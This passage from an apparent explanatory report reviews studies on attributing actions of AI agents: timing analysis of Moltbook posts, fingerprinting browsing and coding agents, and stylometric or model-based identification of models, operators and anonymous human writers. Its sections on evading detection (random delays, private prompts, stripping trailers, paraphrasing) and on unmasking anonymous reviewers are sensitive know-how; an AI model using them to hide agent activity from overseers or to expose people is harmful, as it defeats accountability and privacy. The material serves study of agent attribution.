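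In the extended version, the relationship almost vanished. Li measured it with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The value was 0.04 for timing and content, which was not statistically significant, and 0.04 for timing and ownership. This counts against the method by the standard Li set in the first version, but Li treats the result as informative, arguing that timing and content capture separate dimensions of human influence.

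An operator might write a promotional task into the heartbeat checklist, which would produce promotional posts at regular times, and another might chat with an agent about philosophy at odd hours. Li's topic groups contain a likely case of scheduled promotion. One group has 156 posts about "CLAW Mint", which refers to creating units of a cryptocurrency token, and Li counts 64 per cent of them as autonomous. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe posts that mint CLAW as automated operations, and it's hard to believe that many agents started minting without an owner who wanted the tokens.

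But a lack of association would also appear if one of the measures picked up only noise. Li did not run the language-model ratings on the added posts, so the content labels in the extended version came from phrase matching, which Li admits may miss subtle differences. Without ground truth, we cannot tell whether the timing measure, the phrase matching or both failed.

The timing evidence is stronger for four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Together they wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4 per cent of the comments in the first version. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Of their comments with a readable time, 99.8 per cent came on 5 February. They mostly chose new posts with few upvotes, where an early comment would be easy to see. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts.

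Li also compared the text of the four accounts' comments, converting each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculating how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. Two comments by the same account had an average similarity of 0.157 among these four and 0.258 among ordinary accounts, so the four accounts' comments were more varied. Li writes that this runs counter to the single-operator hypothesis and suggests several operators, or one who deliberately varied the prompts. The extended version still concludes that a single controller ran the accounts.

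Comments from two different accounts in the group had an average similarity of 0.160, almost the same as two comments from one account. A single pool of prompts feeding all four accounts would produce this result, but so might four unrelated programs that each wrote short replies to whatever post came up. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need to know how similar the comments of unrelated accounts usually are.

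Separately run accounts could also produce this timing, but that explanation fits less well. Programs that watch the same feed often reply close together, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that more than half of first comments on Moltbook arrived within a minute of the post. But the four accounts took an average of about 12 minutes to reach a post, so their median gap of 12 seconds is unlikely to be the result of each one reacting independently as soon as the post appeared. The concentration on one day is less distinctive, because sitewide comments peaked at 2.2 million in a single day between 4 and 6 February. The accounts probably shared an operator, or at least a program, but their timing doesn't identify the operator.

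Li reports that the four accounts' share of comments fell afterwards from 32.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But Li collected every available comment only up to 5 February, and after that concentrated on posts with many comments. The change in sampling may therefore explain part of the fall.

Li treats mechanical timing in these accounts as a sign of human manipulation, but regular timing in posts as a sign of autonomy. Both readings can be right, since a script that runs every few seconds is different from an agent that runs every four hours. In each case the timing shows that a machine controlled the pace, but not whether a person told it what to say.

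### Is architecture the more robust evidence?

Li draws the general lesson that "architectural constraints—not sophisticated content analysis—may be the most robust avenue for attribution". This is plausible because a prompt can easily change an agent's wording, while the agent's software limits when and how it can act, and those limits leave traces even when the agent writes about something new.

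The study doesn't establish that timing is better evidence than content, however. Li never tested timing against a sophisticated analysis of content on the same agents, with known answers. Timing did not agree with a set of phrase patterns, and the main evidence that timing was the better of the two is the shutdown, which is too weak to support that conclusion.

Li also argues that the heartbeat's rhythm is difficult to fake, because posting every four hours by hand takes sustained effort. But the operator of tallow_9 could simply add "accuse Mara of selling stolen frames" to the agent's HEARTBEAT.md file, and the agent would post the accusation at its next scheduled visit. Li later concedes that operators could schedule their prompts, and suggests that the content might still reveal their involvement. The timing evidence then depends on content, the kind of evidence it was supposed to improve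 on.

A constraint's robustness depends on who can change it. Operators can change the heartbeat at any time, and Moltbook changed the recommended interval for everyone. The latency bound discussed earlier is harder to get around, because no operator can change how fast people read and type.

The individual intervals between posts may be more useful to Mara than the CoV. Suppose tallow_9 has posted within a minute of every fourth hour for three weeks, and the accusation appeared 90 minutes off schedule. Something other than the usual timer probably triggered that post. It might have been the operator, or another user who mentioned the agent, since OpenClaw agents can respond to a mention at once. Mara could check the forum for a mention just before the accusation. If she found none, human direction would become more likely, though a retry after a failed connection could also explain the timing.

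Researchers could measure how well any of this works by running agents themselves, as Li recommends. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes a similar experiment. Its researchers ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, using a scheduler that woke each one about 400 times in a week, or roughly every 25 minutes. They analysed the length, style and topics of the agents' posts and comments, but not their timing. Since they knew the schedule, the CoV of those agents' posts would show how often Li's test wrongly flags an unattended agent. A matching group prompted by people at recorded times would show how often the test correctly detects human direction. Nobody yet has a likelihood ratio for posting times, and these two rates would provide one.

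## Telling which agent system acted, from web sessions and code contributions

Researchers have already run controlled tests of this kind to identify which AI system carried out an action, rather than who controlled it. They start the agents themselves, or collect work whose origin other records establish, so they can count how often a classifier is right. In a 2026 study of web sessions, an agent's pauses were the most useful evidence for identifying the model. In another study that year, of code contributions, what the agent wrote about its work was much better evidence of which agent it was than the code.

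### What a website can record

Suppose tallow_9 looked through the online shop where Mara lists her stock before it accused her. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) asked whether a site owner who already knew that such a visitor was an agent could tell which language model was behind it. They used only what the visitor did on the page and ignored network addresses and browser headers, which an operator can fake.

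A small script recorded each time the agent clicked, pressed a key, scrolled, moved to a new page, left a page or selected a text box, and timed each action to the millisecond. From each session the researchers computed 41 numbers. Many describe pauses, such as the time before the first action, the average gap between clicks and how much the gaps vary. Others describe where on the screen the agent clicked, how far it scrolled and how often it clicked links. One is the share of key presses that used keys like Enter, Tab and the arrows.

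The team ran 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several versions of Qwen. All used the same framework, Midscene.js, which shows the model screenshots and carries out the clicks and keystrokes the model outputs. Each model attempted 600 questions on Wikipedia and 450 shopping tasks on Amazon, with each site's tasks split into two sets. The best classifier was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on half of the tasks and kept a quarter for the final test.

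The average F1 score across the 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks. Random guessing would score about 0.07. The "up to 96%" in the paper's abstract is the score for a single model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. GLM-4.6V-Flash scored only 0.45 on one of the shopping sets. With two candidate models instead of 14, the average rose to about 0.97.

Across all 14 models, the classifier's success at identifying a model did not correlate significantly with the model's ability, so it was not simply sorting models by ability. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88 per cent of one set of questions correctly and UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered 3 per cent, but UI-TARS-1.5-7B was much easier to identify.

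Mara would need a fairly long visit to tell which agent system was acting. The average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after fifty and 0.72 after a hundred, so she would learn very little from a visit in which an agent opened one listing and left.

### Why random delays are a poor disguise

An operator who knows that pauses can identify the model might add a random delay before each of the agent's actions. When Lugoloobi and colleagues tried this, the score of a classifier trained on ordinary sessions dropped sharply, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy. The retrained classifier relied more on how widely the clicks were spread, on the shares of link clicks and of keys like Enter, and on the variation that remained in the pauses.

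A made-up example shows why the damage doesn't last. Suppose one model pauses for 4 seconds on average and another for 9, and the operator adds a random delay of up to 5 seconds. The averages rise to 6.5 and 11.5. A classifier that learned the old averages may now mistake the first model for a third one, but the two models are still 5 seconds apart, and over fifty pauses the added randomness moves each model's average only about 0.2 seconds from its new value. The operator could hide the model better by holding every action until, say, 20 seconds after the last one, so that fast and slow models kept the same pace. The researchers did not test this.

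They tested a standard prompt that told four models to begin with one short search, inspect the results in order, avoid going back to pages and stop once they had chosen a product. The F1 of a classifier trained on the original prompts fell from 0.917 to 0.443. After retraining on sessions with the new prompt, it scored 0.955, slightly higher than before. But retraining requires labelled sessions that use the same prompt, and a site owner can produce these only after working out what the prompt tells the agent to do. A prompt that the operator keeps private or changes often may therefore still make the agent harder to identify.

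### The model and its framework

Changing the framework lowered the classifier's scores more than either disguise did. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated the test with six of the models in a second framework, Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as a screenshot. Classifiers trained and tested in the same framework scored about 0.8. Those trained in one framework and tested in the other scored between 0.10 and 0.21, where guessing would score 0.17. Training on both frameworks raised the scores to between 0.74 and 0.81.

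A classifier trained on one task can also fail on another. One trained on Wikipedia sessions scored 0.30 on Amazon sessions. The F1 for identifying Qwen3.5-27B was above 0.9 on both sets of Wikipedia questions when the training sessions came from the same set, and below 0.02 when they came from the other set. The classifier learns how a model behaves in a particular framework on a particular kind of task.

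The framework that runs a model leaves its own traces in a web session. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) recorded the request timing, connection details and page behaviour of six web-agent systems. A simple decision tree separated all six without error in a controlled test, even though three of them ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) distinguished seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Some pasted text into forms while others typed it key by key, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. These behaviours probably come from the tools that the framework gives the model, and would persist if the model changed.

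Pauses also include the time a server takes to run the model and return its answer. Nine of the 14 models ran on the researchers' own hardware and five through outside services, so part of a model's apparent tempo may come from its server. Lugoloobi and colleagues checked this for three models by changing the serving software. Classifiers trained with one serving program and tested with the other scored 0.83 to 0.84, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 when trained on both. The team did not vary the hardware or its location, but moving a model to faster chips might also change its signature.

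### What coding agents write about their changes

On GitHub, programmers propose a change to a project by opening a pull request. It contains the new code, a commit message for each step of the work, and a title and description for the project's maintainers. A developer can run a coding agent and submit the result under their own name, so the account may not show that an agent did the work.

In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) tries to identify which coding agent made a pull request from the pull request itself. The study uses 33,580 pull requests from the public AIDev dataset, each made by one of five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code. Ghaleb gives the classifier the title and description, the commit messages, the added code and 41 simple measures, such as the length of the description, the number of files changed and the hour of submission. Software converts each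 text into a list of numbers. A neural network then learns to transform these lists so that pull requests from the same agent end up close together, and the classifier assigns a new pull request to the agent whose average is nearest.

On a sample in which the agents were more evenly represented, the F1 scores were:

| Evidence | F1 |
|---|---|
| Added code | 0.589 |
| Commit messages | 0.771 |
| Title and description | 0.825 |
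| The 41 measures | 0.847 |
| Title, description and commit messages | 0.890 |
| The same text plus the 41 measures | 0.909 |
| All of the above plus the code | 0.907 |

Adding the code to the text did not improve the classifier's results. Earlier research on human programmers found that coding style was the main clue to authorship. Ghaleb suggests that agents differ less in their code because their makers optimise them to write conventional code. The test may understate how well code identifies an agent, since it used only the first 4,000 characters of each change. But hand-built code measures, which were not subject to that limit, scored just 0.34.

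The agents write in visibly different ways. The median commit message is 35 characters long for Codex and 231 for Claude Code. Claude Code wrote a summary line followed by bullet points in 74 per cent of its pull requests. Copilot opened 97 per cent of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan".

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, also found messages more useful than code, but their task was to separate agents' commits from people's. They used 2.7 million commits and removed the agents' signatures. Messages alone gave an AUC of 0.859 and code alone 0.716. However, much of the difference between agents' and people's commits was in length. When they compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, the AUC of their main detector for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to guessing. An operator who told the agent to keep its messages short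 would probably remove much of this evidence.

### Habits and removable labels

Coding agents often label their own work. Claude Code, for instance, adds a trailer, a line at the end of a commit message that names Claude as co-author, which users can turn off or replace. Ghaleb contrasts labels like this with workflow habits such as Copilot's "Initial plan", which reveals the agent although nobody meant it as a signature. To find out how much the labels contribute, Ghaleb removed trailers, links to the tools, standard templates and mentions of the agents' names. These are the F1 scores from text alone, with the agents in their natural proportions:

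| Agent | Pull requests | Labels left in | Labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.945 | 0.878 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.717 | 0.446 |

Claude Code loses 0.271, about thirty times as much as Codex, and the trailer accounts for 0.214 of that. The reason is how AIDev identified each agent's pull requests. Copilot and Devin submit work through their own accounts, and AIDev recognises Cursor and Codex mainly by other technical records. Claude Code works under the developer's account, so AIDev could find its pull requests only by the trailer, and all 458 of them have one. A classifier that relies on the trailer is therefore using the same rule that AIDev used to label the pull requests as Claude Code's.

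The classifier does this less well than a plain text search for the co-author line would. The search would find all 458 of the agent's pull requests and wrongly flag about 66 (0.2 per cent) of the other agents', for an F1 of about 0.93, compared with the classifier's 0.717.

The final score of 0.446 also reflects how rare Claude Code is in the data, where it made 1.4 per cent of the pull requests. Codex made 65 per cent, so a program that answered "Codex" every time would score 0.79 on Codex. On the more even sample, with the labels removed and the 41 measures included, the score for Claude Code was 0.616. But rarity doesn't explain why the score fell when Ghaleb removed the labels, because the proportions stayed the same.

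Detection of hidden use may still be worse than 0.446, because the 458 pull requests come from developers who left the trailer switched on. A developer who switches it off to avoid notice may also rewrite the agent's messages.

Habits and labels are harder to separate than Ghaleb's examples suggest. A developer can delete the words "Initial plan" almost as easily as a trailer. Horikawa and colleagues treat the phrase as a leftover signature and remove it. When they left in both the phrase and the co-author trailers, one detector's AUC for Copilot on commits of similar size rose from 0.737 to 0.907. Copilot's score of 0.971 in the table comes from text that still contains the phrase, so it measures how identifiable Copilot is when the developer hasn't removed it.

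An agent's behaviour also changes with new versions. Horikawa and colleagues found that the AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of its commits carried a standard template. When Ghaleb trained the classifier on the earliest 70 per cent of pull requests and tested it on the rest, Devin's score dropped to 0.71 and Cursor's to 0.65.

Labels that agents add to their commits can also be mistaken for writing habits. An earlier paper, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026), found that the pattern of multi-line commit messages was the strongest sign of Codex. *AgenTag* shows that trailers can distort this measure, because a one-line message with a trailer counts as multi-line. Removing trailers reduced the share of multi-line messages from 84 to 28 per cent for Devin and from 55 to 2 per cent for Copilot. Codex may therefore have stood out partly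 because other agents added trailers.

### Why the two settings favour different evidence

Neither study compared pauses with text on the same actions, so neither shows which is better evidence. A browsing agent may take a hundred actions in a session, each with a timestamp. It writes little besides search terms, and Lugoloobi and colleagues left out what it wrote. A pull request contains paragraphs of text but no record of how long the agent paused between steps. Ghaleb's only timing measures are the hour and day of submission and whether it was on a weekend or during business hours.

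A post on Mara's forum is more like a pull request than a web session, since it comes with some text and a single timestamp. Stylometry, which identifies authors by measurable writing habits, is therefore more likely to identify the model behind tallow_9 than an analysis of its pauses, unless the agent also visited a site that recorded them.

The two classifiers also identify different things. Lugoloobi and colleagues held the framework constant and identified the model, while Ghaleb identified products, each of which combines a model with a framework and its templates. If Copilot switched to another model, its pull requests might still open with "Initial plan".

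### Agents missing from the training data

The scores for identifying a system come mostly from closed-set tests, in which every test case comes from a system included in the classifier's training data. In practice, tallow_9 might run on a model released after the classifier was trained. A closed-set classifier has no "none of these" option, so it would assign tallow_9 to the most similar system in its training data.

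An open-set test leaves one system out of the classifier's training data and checks whether the classifier flags that system's work as unfamiliar. For browsing agents, the AUC was above 0.6 for most models, only modestly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models to identify when it was included in training, but when it was left out, it scored 0.38 on one shopping set, meaning that the classifier tended to rate its sessions as more familiar than those of the models in the training data.

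Ghaleb's method did better, with an average AUC of 0.837. Devin was the easiest to flag as new, at 0.906, while Codex and Claude Code were among the hardest, at about 0.8. The test removes Codex from training, so its score can't be due to its dominance of the training data, which is Ghaleb's explanation. A possible reason is that its short, plain messages resemble the shortest ones that other agents write. The method can also add a new agent from ten labelled examples without retraining the network. After that, the average F1 across all five agents was 0.674, and the new agent's was 0.551.

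A detector can have a fair AUC and still miss almost all the commits from an agent it wasn't trained on. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of training, their main detector still ranked its commits above human ones with an AUC of 0.702. But at the cut-off they had chosen using the other agents, it caught only 0.5 per cent of Claude Code's commits.

When agents write few of the commits, most of a detector's flags can be wrong, even with familiar agents. In the same study, agents wrote 5.9 per cent of the commits. The detector with the highest precision caught about half of these, but two out of three commits it flagged were by people. A flag therefore raises the odds that an agent wrote a commit from about 1:16 to about 1:2, a likelihood ratio of about 8. Horikawa and colleagues recommend using the detector to decide which commits to look at first, and it is accurate enough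 for that.

### From the system to the operator

Even a perfect classifier would identify only a system that many operators share, so its usefulness to Mara depends on what she knows about which models her suspects use. Suppose she has five equally likely suspects and a classifier that identifies the right model 75 per cent of the time, with its errors spread evenly over 13 others. It picks any particular wrong model about 1.92 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 39. If it identifies a model that only one suspect uses, and the other four use other models on the list, the odds on that suspect rise from 1:4 to 39:4, a probability of about 91 per cent. If all five use the model, the probability for each stays at 20 per cent.

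Without a list of suspects, knowing which agent system acted mostly points to a vendor. Anyone can download the nine models that Lugoloobi and colleagues ran on their own hardware, so for those there may be no vendor to point to. Operators who don't mind being recognised can have their agents sign web requests cryptographically, but those who want to stay hidden have no reason to.

Operators of the same system customise it differently. Ghaleb notes that custom prompts and instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which tells Claude Code how to work on a project, can change an agent's style and make the system harder to recognise. These changes might also help distinguish operators, but neither Ghaleb nor Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell apart two operators of the same system.

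## What an agent's writing reveals about its model and its operator

Most of the wording in tallow_9's posts comes from its language model, which thousands of other operators may also use. The operator shapes the rest through configuration files, past conversations and any documents the agent can read. Stylometry could in principle detect both influences, but so far it has been good at identifying the company that made the model and poor at identifying the operator.

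### How to measure style

The literary scholar John Burrows published one of the simplest measures of style, Delta, in 2002. It uses very common words such as "the" and "but", because writers need them whatever the topic and rarely choose them deliberately. For each word, an investigator counts how often it occurs per 1,000 words of a text, subtracts the average for a reference collection, and divides by the standard deviation across that collection. The result is a z-score, which shows how unusual the text's use of the word is. Delta is the average gap between two texts' z-scores over n words:

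Delta = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)|) / n

The lower the Delta, the more alike the texts. Suppose Mara gathers everything tallow_9 has posted and compares it with the posts of two agents whose operators she knows. These are invented rates per 1,000 words:

| Word | Forum average | Standard deviation | tallow_9 | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 10 | 60 | 58 | 45 |
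| but | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| I | 20 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

The z-scores are 1.0, −1.5 and −1.5 for tallow_9, 0.8, −1.0 and −1.0 for Agent A, and −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5 for Agent B.

Delta to Agent A = (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.40

Delta to Agent B = (1.5 + 2.0 + 0) / 3 = 1.17

Agent A is the closer match to tallow_9. Dividing each difference in word use by that word's standard deviation keeps "the" from dominating the comparison. Agent B differs from tallow_9 by 15 uses of "the" and only 4 of "but", yet the difference in "but" counts for more because writers on the forum vary less in how often they use that word.

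Real comparisons use the frequencies of a hundred or more words in long samples of text. The accusation against Mara would be far too short by itself, because in a post of 150 words, one extra "but" raises the rate by 6.7 per 1,000, which is more than three standard deviations here. A low Delta may also mean only that Agent A and tallow_9 use the same model, in which case Agent A's operator is no more suspect than anyone else who uses that model.

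### Asking a language model who wrote a text

Delta can choose only among the samples an investigator supplies. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading language models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates, so they had to answer from what they had learned in training.

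The models were very good at telling whether an AI had written a text at all. On about 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people. A test this accurate could help Mara check whether somebody stole tallow_9's forum key and typed the accusation by hand, although a thief could also have pasted in text from a chatbot.

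Desai and colleagues also asked who had come up with a text's ideas, which is closer to the question of whether a person directed the post. In a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited the ideas to a person in 99.3 per cent of the cases where a person had the ideas and an AI wrote the prose. This doesn't refute the argument that outsiders can't tell a directed post from a self-initiated one, because the texts in this group were human writing that a model had edited, sometimes very lightly, and so were full of a person's claims and details. An operator who types "accuse Mara of selling stolen frames" supplies only one idea, and the model invents the rest.

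The researchers had 34 models from 11 companies each write 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces. Five models then tried to identify which AI wrote the texts. The table shows the percentage of texts for which each of the five identified the right company or the exact model.

| Detector | Company, all texts | Company, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Company, texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
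|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8 | 97.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6 | 58.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1 | 28.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Even the best detector named the specific model behind only about one text in nine, although the paper's conclusion says that leading models can do this. The detectors usually named an older model from the same company. Fable 5.2 got the exact model right for 64 per cent of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A detector can hardly name a model that people had barely written about when the detector's training data was collected. It can still recognise the company, because a company's models keep some habits from one release to the next. Opus 5.5 reliably named the companies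 behind two models released after it.

The detectors explained their answers, and the three best largely agreed on what distinguishes each company's writing. They described GPT as hedging its claims, pointing out gaps in the evidence and relying on aphorisms. They associated Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives, clichés and invented sources. They also used punctuation, such as the spaces Claude puts around dashes and Gemini's mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. Punctuation is unreliable evidence on a forum, because software that converts every straight quotation mark to a curly one would erase that sign of Gemini and might make another model's post look more like GPT's.

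### Claude, or a model that writes like Claude

A verdict of "Claude" is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The three best detectors also labelled as Claude at least 89 per cent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and by Zhipu's GLM-5.3. If a detector labels 99.8 per cent of Claude's texts and 89 per cent of Kimi K3's as Claude, the likelihood ratio between the two is only about 1.1. Mara could safely drop GPT from her list but would learn almost nothing about whether tallow_9 runs on Claude or Kimi K3. Which of the two it runs on matters because anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it privately, in which case Anthropic would have no record of the accusation.

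Desai and colleagues considered several explanations for the confusion, such as distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has publicly accused several companies, including Moonshot and Zhipu, of doing this with Claude. Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93 per cent of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77 per cent of those by Kimi K2.6, the two releases before K3, so Kimi's writing seems to have changed with K3.

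Alternatively, a detector may guess a familiar company when it reads text from a model released after its training data ends. The researchers tested this by looking at the reasons the detectors gave. For most of the downloadable models that detectors mistook for Claude, the detectors cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests they were guessing a familiar company. But for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all three detectors noted the same dry wit as in Claude's texts. Opus 5.5 also noted Claude's habit of ending a text by returning to its opening, and Argon noted Claude's spaced dashes.

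The reasons a detector gives for attributing a text to Claude probably reflect something in the text. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed about nine in ten texts by an older model, Kimi K2, to Claude, but found far fewer of Claude's traits in them than in other texts they attributed to Claude. If the reasons were invented to fit the verdict, they might have been similar for both sets of texts.

The companies' models may also be converging on one style. Other researchers have found that recent models share a dense prose that people find hard to read. When Desai's team statistically removed this density in a separate analysis, the shifts towards Claude and GPT remained. xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models shifted towards GPT, and the detectors found several of GPT's traits in them.

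Distillation is the most plausible explanation for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and fallback is the most plausible for most of the others. But similar style doesn't prove deliberate copying. The paper cites an estimate that AI generated 31 per cent of good-quality web text from August 2026, so a new model can pick up Claude's style from ordinary web pages. That would more likely produce a gradual drift than the abrupt change between Kimi K2.6 and K3.

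### Style under fixed instructions

The models in that study wrote from short briefs, whereas tallow_9 writes under a SOUL.md file that gives it a personality. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tested models that had been given a fixed role, in a system where several models assess political statements. The system's designers removed the models' names from the prompts because models may favour other models they recognise. Dietrich asked whether the models could still be identified from the resulting texts.

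Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analysed the same 55 statements under the same instructions, so differences between their texts had to come from the models. Dietrich trained T5, a small language model, to label each analysis with the model that wrote it or as "unknown". It achieved an F1 of 0.991 on statements left out of its training and 0.978 on 24 further statements. GPT-5.2 tended to repeat the phrase "not verifiable as stated", whatever the prompt had concealed. Deleting a name from a prompt does not change how a model writes, and Dietrich concludes that fully hiding the model would require paraphrasing its output.

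When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose among the four named models, it scored 0.705 without examples and 0.996 after seeing forty labelled ones. To match the higher score, Mara would need samples from each candidate model written under instructions like tallow_9's, but those instructions are on the operator's machine.

The "unknown" class also does not show how the method would handle an unfamiliar model, because T5 trained on labelled texts from the two models in that class, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. T5 may have learned to recognise those two models rather than unfamiliar writing in general. All the texts also came from one set of instructions, so the results may not hold for others. Classifiers of web sessions lost most of their accuracy when the task or framework changed.

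### When a person wrote the words

If a person typed the accusation, a language model may be able to name that person. Desai and colleagues tested this on 18,677 texts, including 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviewers' names never became public. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews and the right username for 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments.

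Accuracy varied greatly between writers. On Reddit, Fable 5.2's accuracy was 69 per cent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year and 2 per cent for those who hadn't posted there at all. The researchers had the model rate how well it knew each ICML reviewer's name on a scale from 0 to 3. It correctly attributed 76 per cent of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. A prolific blogger who attacked Mara anonymously would run a real risk of exposure, while a rival dealer who seldom writes online would not.

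On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87 per cent of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 25 per cent. It named the wrong person with a confidence of 80 per cent or more in only 0.3 per cent of its answers. Mara could therefore reasonably treat a confident answer as a lead, but she should expect no useful answer about most people.

Models are much worse at naming a text's author when an AI did the writing. The public texts included 1,559 signed reviews for scientific journals, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, labelled 770 of them as AI-generated. The models named the reviewer for only 1 to 4 per cent of these, while Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 28 per cent of the rest. The comparison is imperfect because reviewers who use AI may also be less well known, but it suggests that a person's style largely disappears when a model does the writing, which would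 make it hard to recognise an agent's operator by style.

Even with human writing, some of the accuracy comes from content rather than style. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 80 per cent of the journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, and 17 per cent of those that didn't. In a smaller test on 34 papers, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 12 per cent of the time from five topic keywords, 53 per cent from the title and abstract, and 76 per cent from the full text. Knowing who works on a subject can therefore account for much of the accuracy.

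### Do agents write like their owners?

Operators still influence what their agents write, and a large enough sample can reveal it. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook agents with the people registered as their owners. They matched 10,659 agents to their owners through the X (formerly Twitter) accounts linked in the agents' profiles. They used the agents' posts from Moltbook's first week and up to ten recent tweets by each owner, excluding tweets in which owners vouched for their agents.

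They then measured 43 features of the owners' and agents' writing. Some concern topics, such as how often a writer mentions cryptocurrency. Others concern moral and political values, emotional tone, and style, such as sentence length and the use of "we". For each feature, they calculated the Spearman correlation between owners and their agents. It is 1 if the owners rank in the same order as their agents, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

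Of the 43 features, 37 showed a statistically significant correlation after a correction for running so many tests. The correlations were weak:

| Feature | Correlation between agent and owner |
|---|---|
| Share of capital letters | 0.174 |
| Words about cryptocurrency | 0.166 |
| Share of negative language | 0.153 |
| Words such as "they" | 0.142 |
| Average length of text | 0.139 |
| Median of all 43 features | 0.067 |

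Luo and colleagues randomly reassigned agents to owners 10,000 times to check whether the correlations arose just because everyone on Moltbook talks about AI and cryptocurrency. The same 37 correlations were higher for the real pairs than for the random ones. They also argue that the effects are respectable in size, because one person's style correlates at only about 0.10 to 0.15 between platforms. However, the paper they cite for that figure is about how speakers in a dialogue adapt to each other's style, so it is doubtful support for the comparison.

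#### Why a correlation doesn't pick out an owner

Even a correlation that certainly exists across thousands of pairs can be nearly useless for identifying one agent's owner. The share of capital letters has the strongest correlation. If it follows a bell curve among both agents and owners, an agent's real owner will be a closer match than a randomly chosen stranger about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Roughly 4,900 of the other 10,658 owners in the study would match the agent better than its real owner.

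Combining all 43 features helps a little. The researchers' overall similarity score, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.070 for real pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.253. If strangers averaged zero with the same spread, the real owner would outscore a random stranger about 58 times in 100. On that assumption, if Mara had tweets from five equally likely suspects, the right one would score highest about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by guessing.

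These rough estimates don't come from the paper, which tested whether agents resemble their owners, not whether an owner can be picked from a list. A classifier trained to match agents to owners might do better, particularly if it gave weight to rare habits, such as an unusual misspelling shared by the agent and one suspect. More text would also help, since the median agent had written only two posts.

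#### Where the resemblance comes from

One explanation is that owners told their agents how to write. To test this, the researchers looked at the 5,278 agents with an empty or nearly empty bio, the short description on an agent's public profile. Among them, 33 of the 37 correlations remained significant, and the median correlation across all 43 features was 0.074, slightly higher than in the full sample.

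This shows that the resemblance doesn't depend on a public bio. It is much weaker evidence about private instructions, because an agent without a bio can still have a long SOUL.md with instructions to sound like its owner. The researchers also found that pairs who were alike in one respect, such as tone, tended to be alike in others, such as style. They think this fits best with agents absorbing their owners' habits through everyday use, but acknowledge that a single file covering all these traits could produce the same pattern.

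Which explanation is right hardly matters for identifying the operator, but it matters more for deciding whether the operator directed a post. Tallow_9 may have become suspicious of second-hand bicycle dealers through months of its operator's complaints, without the operator ever asking it to write about them.

Shared language could explain part of the resemblance. An owner who tweets in Japanese may well have an agent that posts in Japanese, and both would then score near zero on English pronouns and keywords. Randomly reassigning the owners breaks this link, so a shared language would look like a personal resemblance. The researchers don't list a language filter among the steps for building their sample. An agent's language is still a clue to its operator, but millions of other people use the same language.

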